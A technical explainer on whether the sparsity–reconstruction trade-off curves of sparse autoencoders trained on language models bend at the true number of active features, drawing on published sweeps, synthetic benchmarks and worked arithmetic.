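# Knees and elbows in the sparsity–reconstruction curves of sparse autoencoders

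## What the curve plots and why a bend would matter

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few directions taken from a long, learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, train SAEs on language models hoping that each direction will stand for something a person can name. An SAE limited to fewer directions at a time generally reconstructs the state less accurately. When researchers train a series of SAEs at different settings and plot the reconstruction error against the average number of directions in use, they get a falling curve. A recurring question is whether that curve has a bend, which many authors call a "knee" or "elbow", and whether the bend marks the number of features that the language model has active on a typical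 piece of text.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation vector. SAE researchers mostly work with vectors from the residual stream and the MLP (multilayer perceptron). The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads and adds to. It has 512 entries in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, two small open language models. The MLP is a block inside each layer that processes every token separately, and people usually call the entries of its hidden vector the model's neurons.

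A single neuron is often a poor unit of explanation. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They look instead for features, which may point in any direction in the space of activations, and write the activation vector as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

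where $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset, each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction of length one, and $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this token, which is zero for nearly all features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the token "Canada" as an illustration: its vector might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and so on. A bend in the curve would, if all went well, reveal how long that list is on average.

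A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs to represent many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent the extra concepts along directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This causes interference, because a measurement along one direction picks up a little of every other active feature. The interference is tolerable when only a few features are active, but it swamps the signal when too many are. Sparsity also makes it possible to recover the features from the vector. There are more unknown feature strengths than entries in the vector, so ordinary algebra cannot determine the strengths, and the problem is solvable only if we assume that nearly all of them are zero.

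### The autoencoder

An SAE learns its list of directions from data. The encoder turns the activation vector into a usually longer vector of hidden units, called latents, and the decoder adds up one direction for each active latent. A latent, which is something the SAE has learned, need not coincide with a feature, which is a direction the language model is supposed to use. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary, and the number of latents is the SAE's width.

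Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used one of the simplest designs:

$$\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = M^{T}\mathbf{c}$$

The matrix $M$ has one row per latent. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent stays silent unless its direction is present strongly enough to overcome the bias $\mathbf{b}$. Training minimises

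$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\mathbf{c}\|_1$$

which is the squared error of the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ plus $\alpha$ times the sum of the latents' activations. Researchers would really like to limit the *number* of active latents, but a count jumps from one whole number to the next and gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so they penalise the sum (the L1 norm) as a stand-in. Raising $\alpha$ generally yields a sparser SAE.

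Some later designs drop the penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) adopts the TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher picks $k$ directly. With either design, the researcher has to choose how sparse the SAE will be, because the training loss doesn't determine it.

### The quantities on the plot

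L0 is the average number of latents active per token. The trade-off curve plots reconstruction error against L0 for a series of SAEs trained at different sparsity settings.

Error can be measured in more than one way. Unexplained variance is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations, so 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than always guessing the average vector. Patched loss measures how well the language model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. When Cunningham et al. made this replacement at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose from 25 to 40, so the loss rose from about 3.2 to about 3.7.

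Whether a curve appears to bend also depends on its axes. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 20 active latents is as wide as the step from 100 to 200. A power law is a relation $y = c\,x^{-a}$, in which doubling $x$ multiplies $y$ by the same factor whatever the starting value of $x$. It becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, because $\log y = \log c - a \log x$. On ordinary axes, it drops steeply and then flattens, which can look like a bend even though no value of $x$ is special. This matters for SAEs because Gao and colleagues fitted their SAEs' errors with a smooth formula built from power laws.

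### From a bend to a number of features

The argument that links a bend to the model's own features is short. Suppose that every token has exactly $s$ active features, that these are perpendicular and equally strong, and that the SAE's dictionary contains precisely the right directions. Each active latent then accounts for one feature and removes $1/s$ of the vector's squared length. With $k$ latents active, the share left over is

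$$1 - \frac{k}{s} \quad \text{for } k \le s, \qquad 0 \quad \text{for } k > s.$$

For $s = 20$, five active latents leave 75% of the squared length unexplained, ten leave 50%, and twenty leave none, so a twenty-first cannot reduce the error further. Real activations would presumably also contain some noise, so the curve would fall slowly past $s$ instead of lying flat, but the change of slope would still be clear, and one could read $s$ off the horizontal axis.

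If a bend in the curve could show which SAE to use, it would settle a choice that researchers otherwise make by judgement. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric for judging whether a decomposition was good, but found none satisfactory. They had hoped that the best SAE would be the one that minimised the total information in the autoencoder and the data together. But this quantity did not generally track either sparsity or how interpretable the latents seemed, and runs with an L0 in the hundreds and low error could score better than much sparser ones. They relied instead on several signals, including manual inspection, how often latents fire, reconstruction error, and experiments on toy models with known features.

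Cunningham and colleagues mention "enumerative safety", the idea of listing all of a model's features and using the complete list to guarantee that the model will not do something dangerous, such as deceive people. A complete list makes most sense if there is one correct list. A sharp bend at a definite number of active latents would suggest, but not prove, that the activations decompose in one preferred way.

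### The 2023 sweep

The same paper contains the first explicit test. The researchers ran a language model over text from the Pile, a large public corpus, stored the activations at one layer, and trained SAEs with different values of $\alpha$. They report in the appendix on training that they consistently found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. The accompanying plot shows unexplained variance against the average number of active latents for the MLP at layer 0. They took the absence of a "bump" or "knee" as "some evidence" that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations into a sparse basis, but added that confirming this would take many more experiments.

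The paper cites earlier experimental and theoretical work in which an L1 penalty recovers the true features of data that really do consist of sparse combinations of features. The reasoning is presumably that if language-model activations were data of that kind, some range of $\alpha$ should produce the right dictionary, and raising $\alpha$ beyond that range should force the SAE to leave out features the model uses, visibly increasing the reconstruction error. The researchers saw no point on the curve where this happened.

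The argument is reasonable, but little evidence supports it. The appendix gives it two sentences, with no fitted curve and no criterion for what counts as a knee. The only supporting plot covers a single MLP sublayer, and its caption does not name the model. The paper mostly studies the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. A companion plot repeats the sweep for several training lengths, which at least shows how the curve moves as the SAEs converge.

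The design also had features that could have hidden a bend:

- The encoder and decoder shared one matrix, an arrangement known as tied weights. The authors chose it because the direction that detects a feature ought to resemble the direction that defines it, and because it halves the memory. They saw no loss of performance from it on the residual stream but some loss on MLP data, and the published curve comes from an MLP.
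- Training used 5 to 50 million activation vectors for one to three epochs, and a run finished in under an hour on one GPU. Bricken and colleagues, working on a one-layer model at about the same time, used 8 billion data points and found that more data made their latents look sharper.
- Many latents in the MLP dictionaries were dead, meaning that they never fired. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as the MLP has neurons, fewer than half might be active enough for the authors to interpret. Early layers were the exception, so layer 0 was probably one of the better places to look.

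The L1 penalty also makes a bend harder to locate when the curve is traced by varying the penalty's coefficient $\alpha$. Suppose a feature has strength $m$ and its direction is perpendicular to everything else active on the token. Minimising $(m - c)^2 + \alpha c$ over the latent's activation $c$ gives $c = m - \alpha/2$, so the latent is always too weak. Gao and colleagues list this bias among their reasons for preferring TopK. Raising $\alpha$ switches off the weakest latents and also weakens the rest, so the error can rise while the number of active latents stays the same.

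A smooth curve is weaker evidence against a characteristic number of features than a sharp bend would be for one, because the curve could be smooth even if such a number existed. Tokens may differ in how many features they have active, or the features on a single token may differ widely in strength, and either would smooth out the bend. The 2023 result therefore counts against the simple picture in which features are equally strong and every token has the same number active, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a correct decomposition exists. After finding no bend, the 2023 paper set $\alpha$ partly by looking at how many latents stayed alive.

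### Three views of L0

Much of the field has continued to treat L0 as a free choice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that most papers evaluate SAEs over a range of L0 values and treat all sufficiently low values as equally valid. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* gives the same account. Both accounts come from critics of the practice, but recent work supports their description. For its TopK baselines, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports 40 sweeps with $k$ between 8 and 128, and describes choosing the SAE with the best trade-off, where any sparser SAE has a higher loss and any SAE with a lower loss is less sparse. Every point on the lower edge of a trade-off curve meets that condition, so it cannot single out one SAE. The selection depends on the further requirement that the sparsity should match "human expectations".

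A decent argument for this attitude is that different uses favour different values of L0. Gao and colleagues found that raising L0 made latents harder to explain by simple patterns of tokens, but it also made single latents better at detecting known concepts such as sentiment and gave them more narrowly targeted effects on the model's output. (All of these trends broke down once L0 came close to the dimension of the activations.) *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite built on synthetic data with known features, also shows a trade-off. A higher L0 there raises recall, the share of a feature's occurrences that the matching latent catches, and lowers precision, the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is really present. Someone who wants to miss nothing will therefore prefer a larger L0 than someone who wants no false alarms. But this benchmark has a true average number of active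 features by construction, so a correct L0 can exist even when the most useful L0 depends on the use. On the free-choice view, a bend would only be a convenient place to stop, where extra latents start to add less accuracy.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hold that L0 has a correct value but that the trade-off curve doesn't show it, because an SAE with too few active latents can lower its error by blending features that tend to occur together. If they are right, a smooth curve is no evidence against a correct L0. A bend would not be enough to establish one, because a dictionary of blended features can have lower error than the correct dictionary.

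The remaining possibility, which Cunningham's group suspected, is that there is no single value. The best support comes from work on SAE width. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and found that some carried information the smaller SAE lacked, so the small dictionaries were incomplete. They also trained SAEs on the decoder directions of other SAEs and found that latents from a large dictionary are not indivisible, since they often break down into combinations of latents from a smaller one. They recommend either looking for other methods of finding canonical units or choosing the size of the SAE to suit the task.

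This evidence is about the size of the dictionary, not the number of active latents, but it extends easily to the latter. If a wide SAE has a latent for "country in North America" where a narrower one has separate latents for "country" and "North America", the token "Canada" activates one fewer latent in the wide SAE, even though the language model is the same. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who defend the idea of a correct L0, partly concede this difficulty. They suspect that in one SAE with an L0 of 750, some latents fired too often while others fired too rarely, and they expect both to happen over a range of L0 values.

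However, some latents recur across models, which is hard to explain if they are just an arbitrary choice of units. Bricken and colleagues trained two language models from different random starts and found a latent for Arabic script in each, with activations that correlated at 0.91. They remain agnostic about whether networks are composed of features, but take results like this as a hint that features exist beyond any one model. A recurring latent for Arabic script doesn't establish that there is a unique and complete list of features, and the number of active features per token is only well defined if something close to that list exists. If it doesn't, bends may still appear in particular sweeps, but they would probably move when the width of the SAE changes.

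## What the curve looks like when the number of active features is known

Nobody knows how many features a language model has active on a token, so a bend in a real sweep can't be checked against the true number. Synthetic data make this check possible. The researcher chooses the feature directions and how often each one is active, adds up the active ones to make each input, and trains SAEs on these inputs. The average number of active features per input, the true L0, is then known, and the researcher can see whether the curve bends there. Part of the answer needs no training, because the error of an SAE with a correct dictionary can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

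### A correct dictionary

Suppose that the features are perpendicular, that the SAE has exactly one latent for each, and that it always picks the strongest features first. Write $e_1 \ge e_2 \ge \dots \ge e_s$ for the squared strengths of the $s$ features active on a token. Squared lengths of perpendicular vectors add up, so $k$ active latents leave the share

$$R(k) = \frac{e_{k+1} + e_{k+2} + \dots + e_s}{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_s}$$

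of the token's squared length unexplained. One more latent lowers the numerator by $e_{k+1}$. The steepness of the curve at any point is therefore the squared strength of the next feature in line, and a corner appears only where the strengths drop suddenly from one feature to the next. With $s$ equal features the drop comes after the last one, which is why the simple example in the previous section had its corner at $k = s$.

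If the strengths decline gradually, so does the curve. Take a long list of features with $e_i = i^{-p}$ for some $p > 1$. The sum of the terms left over is close to an integral,

$$\sum_{i>k} i^{-p} \approx \int_k^\infty x^{-p}\,dx = \frac{k^{-(p-1)}}{p-1},$$

which is a power law in $k$. For $p = 2$, doubling the number of active latents roughly halves the error, wherever one starts:

| Active latents $k$ | Error left, 20 equal features | Error left, squared strengths $1/i^2$ |
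|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 50% | 5.8% |
| 20 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 40 | 0% | 1.5% |

Cutting the second list off after 20 features does little to make a bend visible at $k = 20$. The twentieth feature then carries only 0.16% of the squared length, so on linear axes the curve is already close to zero well before $k = 20$. On a logarithmic vertical axis the curve would drop sharply near $k = 20$, because the error falls to exactly zero there, but a little noise in the data would hide the drop.

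Noise leaves the corner for equal features where it was, but creates a bend in the curve for power-law features. Suppose a share $\nu$ of the squared length is noise scattered over all directions, so that no single latent can remove much of it. The error becomes roughly $\nu + (1-\nu)R(k)$. On logarithmic axes, the error for the power-law features follows a nearly straight line until it comes close to the noise floor, where it flattens. With $p = 2$, the error due to missing features equals the noise at about $k = 30$ if the noise makes up 2% of the squared length, and at about $k = 60$ if it makes up 1%. Halving the noise doubles the $k$ at which the bend appears although the features are the same, so anyone who read the bend as a count of active features would be measuring the noise instead.

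### Counts that vary from token to token

How much a varying count rounds off the corner depends on the rule that selects the latents. Let all features be equally strong again, and let the number active on a token, $S$, follow a Poisson distribution with mean 11, which is the usual model for counts of many rare, independent events. Under TopK, a token with more than $k$ active features leaves $S - k$ of them out, and a token with fewer leaves none out. The average share of the squared length left over is $E[\max(S-k,\,0)]/11$. At $k = 11$ a standard identity for the Poisson distribution gives

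$$\frac{E[\max(S-11,\,0)]}{11} = \frac{11 \cdot P(S = 11)}{11} \approx 0.119,$$

so about 12% of the error remains at the true L0, where a fixed count would leave nothing.

The steepness of this curve at $k$ is proportional to the share of tokens with more than $k$ active features. That share is 96% at $k = 5$, 42% at $k = 11$ and 3% at $k = 17$, so the curve flattens over about a dozen values of $k$.

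BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, treats $k$ as an average. It ranks the activations of a whole batch of tokens together and keeps the largest ones, so a crowded token can use latents that a simple token doesn't need. In a batch of 1,024 tokens the Poisson model gives 11,264 active features, with a standard deviation of only 106. A budget of 11 latents per token therefore almost exactly covers them:

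| $k$ | Every token has 11 features | Poisson count, TopK | Poisson count, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54.5% | 54.7% | 54.5% |
| 8 | 27.3% | 29.8% | 27.3% |
| 11 | 0% | 11.9% | 0.4% |
| 14 | 0% | 3.3% | 0% |
| 17 | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |

The same data and the same correct dictionary produce a sharp corner under BatchTopK and a gradual bend under TopK, so a smooth TopK curve is compatible with a well-defined average number of active features. Unequal activation strengths can still blur the corner under BatchTopK. It selects the strongest activations in the batch first, so the steepness of the curve at $k$ is the squared strength of the next activation in the pooled ranking. The corner is clear only if the weakest genuine activations are well above the noise.

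### The fifty-feature toy model

A trained SAE need not end up with the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the two cases on data with 50 perpendicular features in a space of 100 dimensions. The most common feature is active with probability 0.345 and the rarest with probability 0.05, with a linear decline in between. A randomly generated correlation matrix makes some pairs of features fire together more often than chance and other pairs less often. The researchers give the true L0 as 11. (The probabilities as printed add up to 9.9, and correlations can't change an average count, so it isn't clear where the difference comes from.)

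They trained BatchTopK SAEs on 15 million samples at a range of L0 values. For comparison, they built what they call a ground-truth SAE, whose encoder and decoder contain the 50 true directions, and varied its $k$ while keeping the directions fixed.

At an L0 of 11, the trained SAE learned the features exactly, so its trade-off curve meets the correct dictionary's there. At lower L0s, the trained SAEs reconstruct better than the correct dictionary. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE has a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. The trained SAE still does better at an L0 of 1, even though its latents barely resemble the features. If a new training method produced the correct dictionary at one of these lower L0s, it would rank below the existing methods on the usual plot.

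The two numbers also matter for finding a bend. If both curves reach about zero at 11, the correct dictionary's curve falls by 4.88 over the last six latents, or 0.81 per latent, while the trained SAEs' curve falls by 2.73, or 0.46 per latent. Training therefore removes nearly half of the slope just before the corner. The corner should still be visible in noiseless data, where the curve to its right is flat, but it might be hard to see in data where the curve also slopes beyond the true L0.

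Part of the gap between 2.73 and 4.88 may come from bias terms rather than blended features. The ground-truth SAE has none, whereas the trained SAEs have a learned offset that can stand in for the average contribution of the features they leave out. The researchers confirmed the blending separately by plotting the cosine similarity between every latent and every true feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent contained pieces of other features. At an L0 of 18, some latents were badly mixed, but many were still correct. The trade-off curve is a poor guide to the damage at an L0 of 18, because the correct dictionary already reaches zero error at the true L0 and no other dictionary can improve on that.

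The order in which an SAE passes through sparsity levels during training also matters. When the researchers gradually lowered L0 from 20 to the true value of 11, the SAE still found the correct features. When they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end of training. A sweep that saves computing time by starting each SAE from the next sparser one would therefore risk carrying blended latents up to the true L0, and could blunt the corner further.

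### Why training leaves the correct dictionary

Two theorems in the appendix to the same paper explain the lower error. The first covers two perpendicular features and an SAE with two latents, tied weights and no biases, in which only one latent may fire at a time. In this case, if the two features are ever active together, the SAE with the lowest expected error has a latent that blends them.

The second theorem extends this to any number of features and latents under TopK. It considers tokens on which features $i$ and $j$ are both active but only latent $i$ is among the $k$ that fire. Now tilt latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$, by adding $\varepsilon$ times the direction of $j$ and rescaling to length one. On those tokens the error in the plane of the two features changes from $m_j^2$ to

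$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2},$$

where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the features. With both strengths equal to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it drops from 1 to 0.802. The tilt does some harm on other tokens. Where feature $i$ is active without $j$, the error rises from 0 to 0.0099, and where both latents fire, it rises from 0 to 0.0198. The saving of 0.198 is twenty times the first cost and ten times the second. Smaller tilts have an even better ratio, since the saving shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and the costs in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. However rare the tokens with an omitted feature are, some tilt is small enough to pay off. The correct dictionary is thus not even a local minimum of the error, and gradient descent will move away from it if it starts there.

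The theorem applies whenever some input has more than $k$ active features. If the number of active features varies between inputs, this can happen under TopK even when $k$ equals the true L0. In the Poisson example, 42% of tokens have more than 11 active features, so at $k = 11$ an SAE without biases could still lower its error by blending. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their BatchTopK results to carry over to TopK but did not test this, and blending may well stop at a higher $k$ under TopK.

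The proof and the experiments conflict on the role of correlation. In a smaller model with five features, a true L0 of 2 and an SAE held at an L0 of 1.8, the researchers started training from the correct dictionary. When one feature was positively correlated with the other four, the latents for those four picked up a positive amount of it. When the correlation was negative, they picked up a negative amount, and when it was zero, there was no blending. But the theorem requires only that features sometimes occur together, which independent features also do. A remark after the proof attributes the negative blending to the sign of the average of $m_i m_j$, which cannot be right as stated, because both strengths are positive.

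The most likely explanation is the bias terms, which the trained SAEs have but the proof leaves out. Once a constant offset supplies the average amount of an omitted feature, tilting a latent towards that feature helps only if the omitted amount is larger than average when the latent fires. This requires a positive correlation between the latent and the feature. If the correlation is negative, tilting away from the feature helps instead. If this explanation is correct, the trained curve falls below the ideal one mainly in data with correlated features. Language surely has correlated features, but nobody knows how strong the correlations between a model's features are, so the size of the effect on a real curve is hard to predict.

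### A corner below the true L0

Blending can also move the corner. To illustrate their first theorem, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use two features of strength 1. Feature $\mathbf{f}_1$ is active alone on 40% of tokens, both features are active on another 40%, and neither is active on 20%. The true L0 is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.2$. With at most one latent per token, the correct dictionary $\{\mathbf{f}_1, \mathbf{f}_2\}$ loses one feature whenever both are present, for an expected error of 0.4. Replacing the first latent with a blend of $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$ in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4, while keeping the second, lowers the expected error to 0.154.

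In the paper's dictionary, the second latent never fires because $\mathbf{f}_2$ never occurs alone. A better dictionary, which the paper doesn't consider, keeps $\mathbf{f}_1$ as one latent and uses $(\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2)/\sqrt{2}$ as the other. A token with only $\mathbf{f}_1$ has projections of 1 on the first latent and 0.71 on the second, so the first fires. A token with both features has projections of 1 and 1.41, so the second fires. In both cases, the firing latent reconstructs the token perfectly. The error is therefore zero, with one latent active on 80% of tokens and none on the rest, an average of 0.8 active latents.

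With BatchTopK the two trade-off curves run as follows:

| Average active latents | Error, $\{\mathbf{f}_1, \mathbf{f}_2\}$ | Error, $\{\mathbf{f}_1, (\mathbf{f}_1+\mathbf{f}_2)/\sqrt{2}\}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The correct dictionary has its corner at the true L0, 1.2. The merged dictionary has a corner at 0.8 and a milder bend at 0.4. By 0.4 it has covered all the tokens with two features, so each further latent explains only one feature. Both bends are real properties of the curve, but neither gives the true L0.

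The data alone don't show that the merged dictionary is wrong. A different generator could have two features that are never active together, one along $\mathbf{f}_1$ with strength 1 and one along $(\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2)/\sqrt{2}$ with strength $\sqrt{2}$. It would produce the same vectors, but its true L0 would be 0.8. Preferring 1.2 requires an extra assumption, for example that features are perpendicular. In the example, $\mathbf{f}_2$ occurs only with $\mathbf{f}_1$, as "poodle" occurs only with "dog". A poodle can be described as a dog with something added or as a separate kind of thing, and the number of active features depends on the description.

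The curve can distinguish the two descriptions if feature strengths vary. If the strengths of $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$ vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the merged latent matches their sum but misses their difference, leaving an average error of $\sigma^2$ on each token where both are active. With $\sigma = 0.15$, that error is 0.0225, against a total squared length of about 2. The curve would still bend conspicuously at 0.8, with a small error left over. To tell the descriptions apart, the researcher needs strengths that vary a good deal or has to look at very small errors.

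Wide dictionaries have more room for this kind of merging. If $\mathbf{f}_2$ also occurred alone, reconstructing everything with one active latent per token would take three latents instead of two. A set of $s$ features can occur in $2^s - 1$ non-empty combinations. If the feature strengths were fixed, a dictionary with one latent for each combination would need only one active latent per token. No SAE has enough latents to cover all combinations of thousands of features, but it could cover the most common ones. The 50-feature toy model left little room for merging, because its ground-truth SAE needs all 50 latents for the 50 features.

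### Benchmarks with thousands of features

The fifty-feature toy model has no superposition, because all its features are perpendicular. In two synthetic data sets from 2026 that do have superposition, the clear corner of the idealised curve is hard to find.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) packed 3,200 random feature directions into 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both the width and the sparsity were correct. In the simpler of their two settings, where all features are equally common, a correct dictionary that always selected the right latents would leave almost no error under BatchTopK and at most about 9% under TopK, by the same Poisson arithmetic as before. Three of the four architectures explained only about 67% of the variance and recovered almost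 none of the features. In the BatchTopK SAE, just 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. This is a single point on the curve, but a third of the variance is left for further latents to explain, so these architectures probably have no corner at 20.

Crowding is one plausible reason. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in magnitude, so twenty active features of strength 1 produce interference of around $\sqrt{20} \times 0.1 \approx 0.45$ along the direction of any inactive feature. With 3,180 inactive features, about 40 would by chance have a projection above 1, the strength of an active feature. An encoder that measured each feature along its own direction would therefore often choose the wrong latents, even with a perfect dictionary. The assumption of perfect selection used to derive the corner fails badly here.

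TopK, the fourth architecture, recovered 99.9% of the features in this setting. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its strict limit on active latents for every token, which leaves training less room for alternative solutions. The result can still be reconciled with the argument that TopK blends features when the number of active features varies. The theorem only guarantees a tilt of some size, and a latent can tilt noticeably and still have a high cosine with its feature. The features here are also independent of one another, so any tilt would probably be spread thinly over thousands of directions.

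In their second setting, some features occur much more often than others, which is closer to what is seen in language models. All four architectures explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features while the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Architectures with equal error at equal L0 had therefore learned very different dictionaries. The researchers add that TopK's advantage did not appear on activations from real language models, and they regard it as an artefact of the simplified data.

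*SynthSAEBench* sweeps L0 on both sides of a known true value. Its standard data set has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and a true L0 of 34. The data set includes correlations and a hierarchy, in which 10,880 of the features form 128 trees and a feature can be active only when its parent is. The researchers trained five architectures with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds at each value. They use the plot of explained variance against L0 to rank the architectures and report no bend at 34.

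Several properties of the benchmark would work against a knee or elbow in the curve. Three quarters of the features have no latent of their own, so the SAE can reduce the error they contribute only by blending features. They also lower the L0 at which a correct narrow dictionary would stop improving, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found when they halved the width in their toy model. The hierarchy contains many pairs like "dog" and "poodle", which favor merged latents. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's, which presumably reduces the error from merging further, because the ratio between the two strengths varies less.

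The benchmark makes it possible to change one property of the data at a time, and three of the paper's experiments that do this are relevant to the curve. All three fix the SAEs' L0 at 25, below the true value.

- When they strengthened the correlations between features, explained variance rose for every architecture except one, and the latents became slightly worse at detecting their features. (The exception was Matryoshka, which trains nested subsets of the latents to reconstruct the input on their own. The authors blame latents that had stopped firing.) This is the effect of the 50-feature model on a larger scale, with correlation lowering the error to the left of the true L0.
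- When they squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, explained variance fell for most architectures but *rose* for Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each contribution before it chooses the next. Its latents matched the true features less well at the same time. The authors conclude that it exploits accidental overlaps between features.
- When they made the strength of each feature vary more from one input to the next, explained variance fell for every architecture. A correct dictionary with perfect selection should have benefited, because a few strong features would then account for most of the squared length. But weak activations are hard to tell from interference, so the SAEs lost more in selection than they gained.

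Matching Pursuit had the lowest reconstruction error of the five architectures on the standard data but recovered features poorly, while Matryoshka recovered them best despite reconstructing poorly. The height of a curve is therefore a poor guide to whether the dictionary behind it is correct, and there is no obvious reason why its shape should be more reliable.

Even when the features are known, it isn't obvious which L0 is correct. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the same data, again with five architectures and L0 values from 15 to 45, and scored them in two ways. One score compares the directions of the latents with those of the true features. The other, an F1 score, combines the precision and recall of each latent. On most architectures, the F1 score has a clear optimum and declines at higher L0, while the match between directions stays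 high. The sharp corner in the curve occurs with a dictionary that matches the true features perfectly, with a cosine of 1. No SAE in the sweep came close to this at any L0, and the average cosine between latents and their assigned features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

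## Choosing the measure of fidelity

Squared error is the obvious vertical axis for synthetic data, because nothing downstream uses the vectors. A language model computes its predictions from its activations, so researchers can also measure how much a reconstruction worsens those predictions. The curves for the two kinds of measure can bend at different L0 values for the same SAEs, and some common normalisations make a bend look sharper or flatter than it is.

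### The formulas

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the activation, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ its reconstruction and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ the average activation. $E$ is an average over tokens, and $L(\cdot)$ is the language model's average loss when its argument replaces the activation.

| Measure | Formula | Perfect value |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $E\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2$ | 0 |
| Unexplained variance | $E\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 \,/\, E\lVert\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2$ | 0 |
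| Cosine similarity | $E\left[\mathbf{x}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}} \,/\, (\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,\lVert\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert)\right]$ | 1 |
| Added patched loss | $\Delta = L(\hat{\mathbf{x}}) - L(\mathbf{x})$ | 0 |
| Loss recovered | $1 - \Delta \,/\, (L(\mathbf{a}) - L(\mathbf{x}))$ | 1 |

In the last row, $\mathbf{a}$ is a deliberately useless replacement, either the zero vector (zero ablation) or the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ (mean ablation). *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) uses the zero vector, so an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2024), a public suite of SAEs and evaluations, uses the same definition and gives its range as 0 to 1, although the score would fall below 0 if a reconstruction hurt the model more than zeros do.

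Papers compute these measures differently. Some divide the squared error by the number of entries in the vector. Gao and colleagues first scale every activation to length one, so that all tokens count equally. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) puts the variance of $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ in the numerator of unexplained variance, which ignores any error that is the same on every token. It plots squared error, unexplained variance and cosine similarity against sparsity for the same SAEs. A bend in all three plots would still be only one piece of evidence, because all three measures are computed from the same pairs of vectors.

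### Constants and ceilings

Dividing a curve by a constant changes its height but leaves every corner at the same L0. Unexplained variance is squared error divided by the variance of the activations, which doesn't depend on the SAE, so the two curves have the same shape. Loss recovered is added loss divided by a constant and then subtracted from one, so its corners are at the same L0 as those of added loss.

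The constant can change how visible a corner is. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, evaluated the SAEBench SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. For the TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, loss recovered is already 95.2% at $k = 20$ and reaches 99.9% at $k = 640$. On an axis from 0 to 100%, the whole sweep is a nearly flat line along the top. Adding the point (0, 0%) to the plot would create a sharp elbow, because the first 20 latents add 95 points and the next 620 add less than 5. The elbow would be at the L0 of the sparsest SAE in the sweep, whatever that happened to be.

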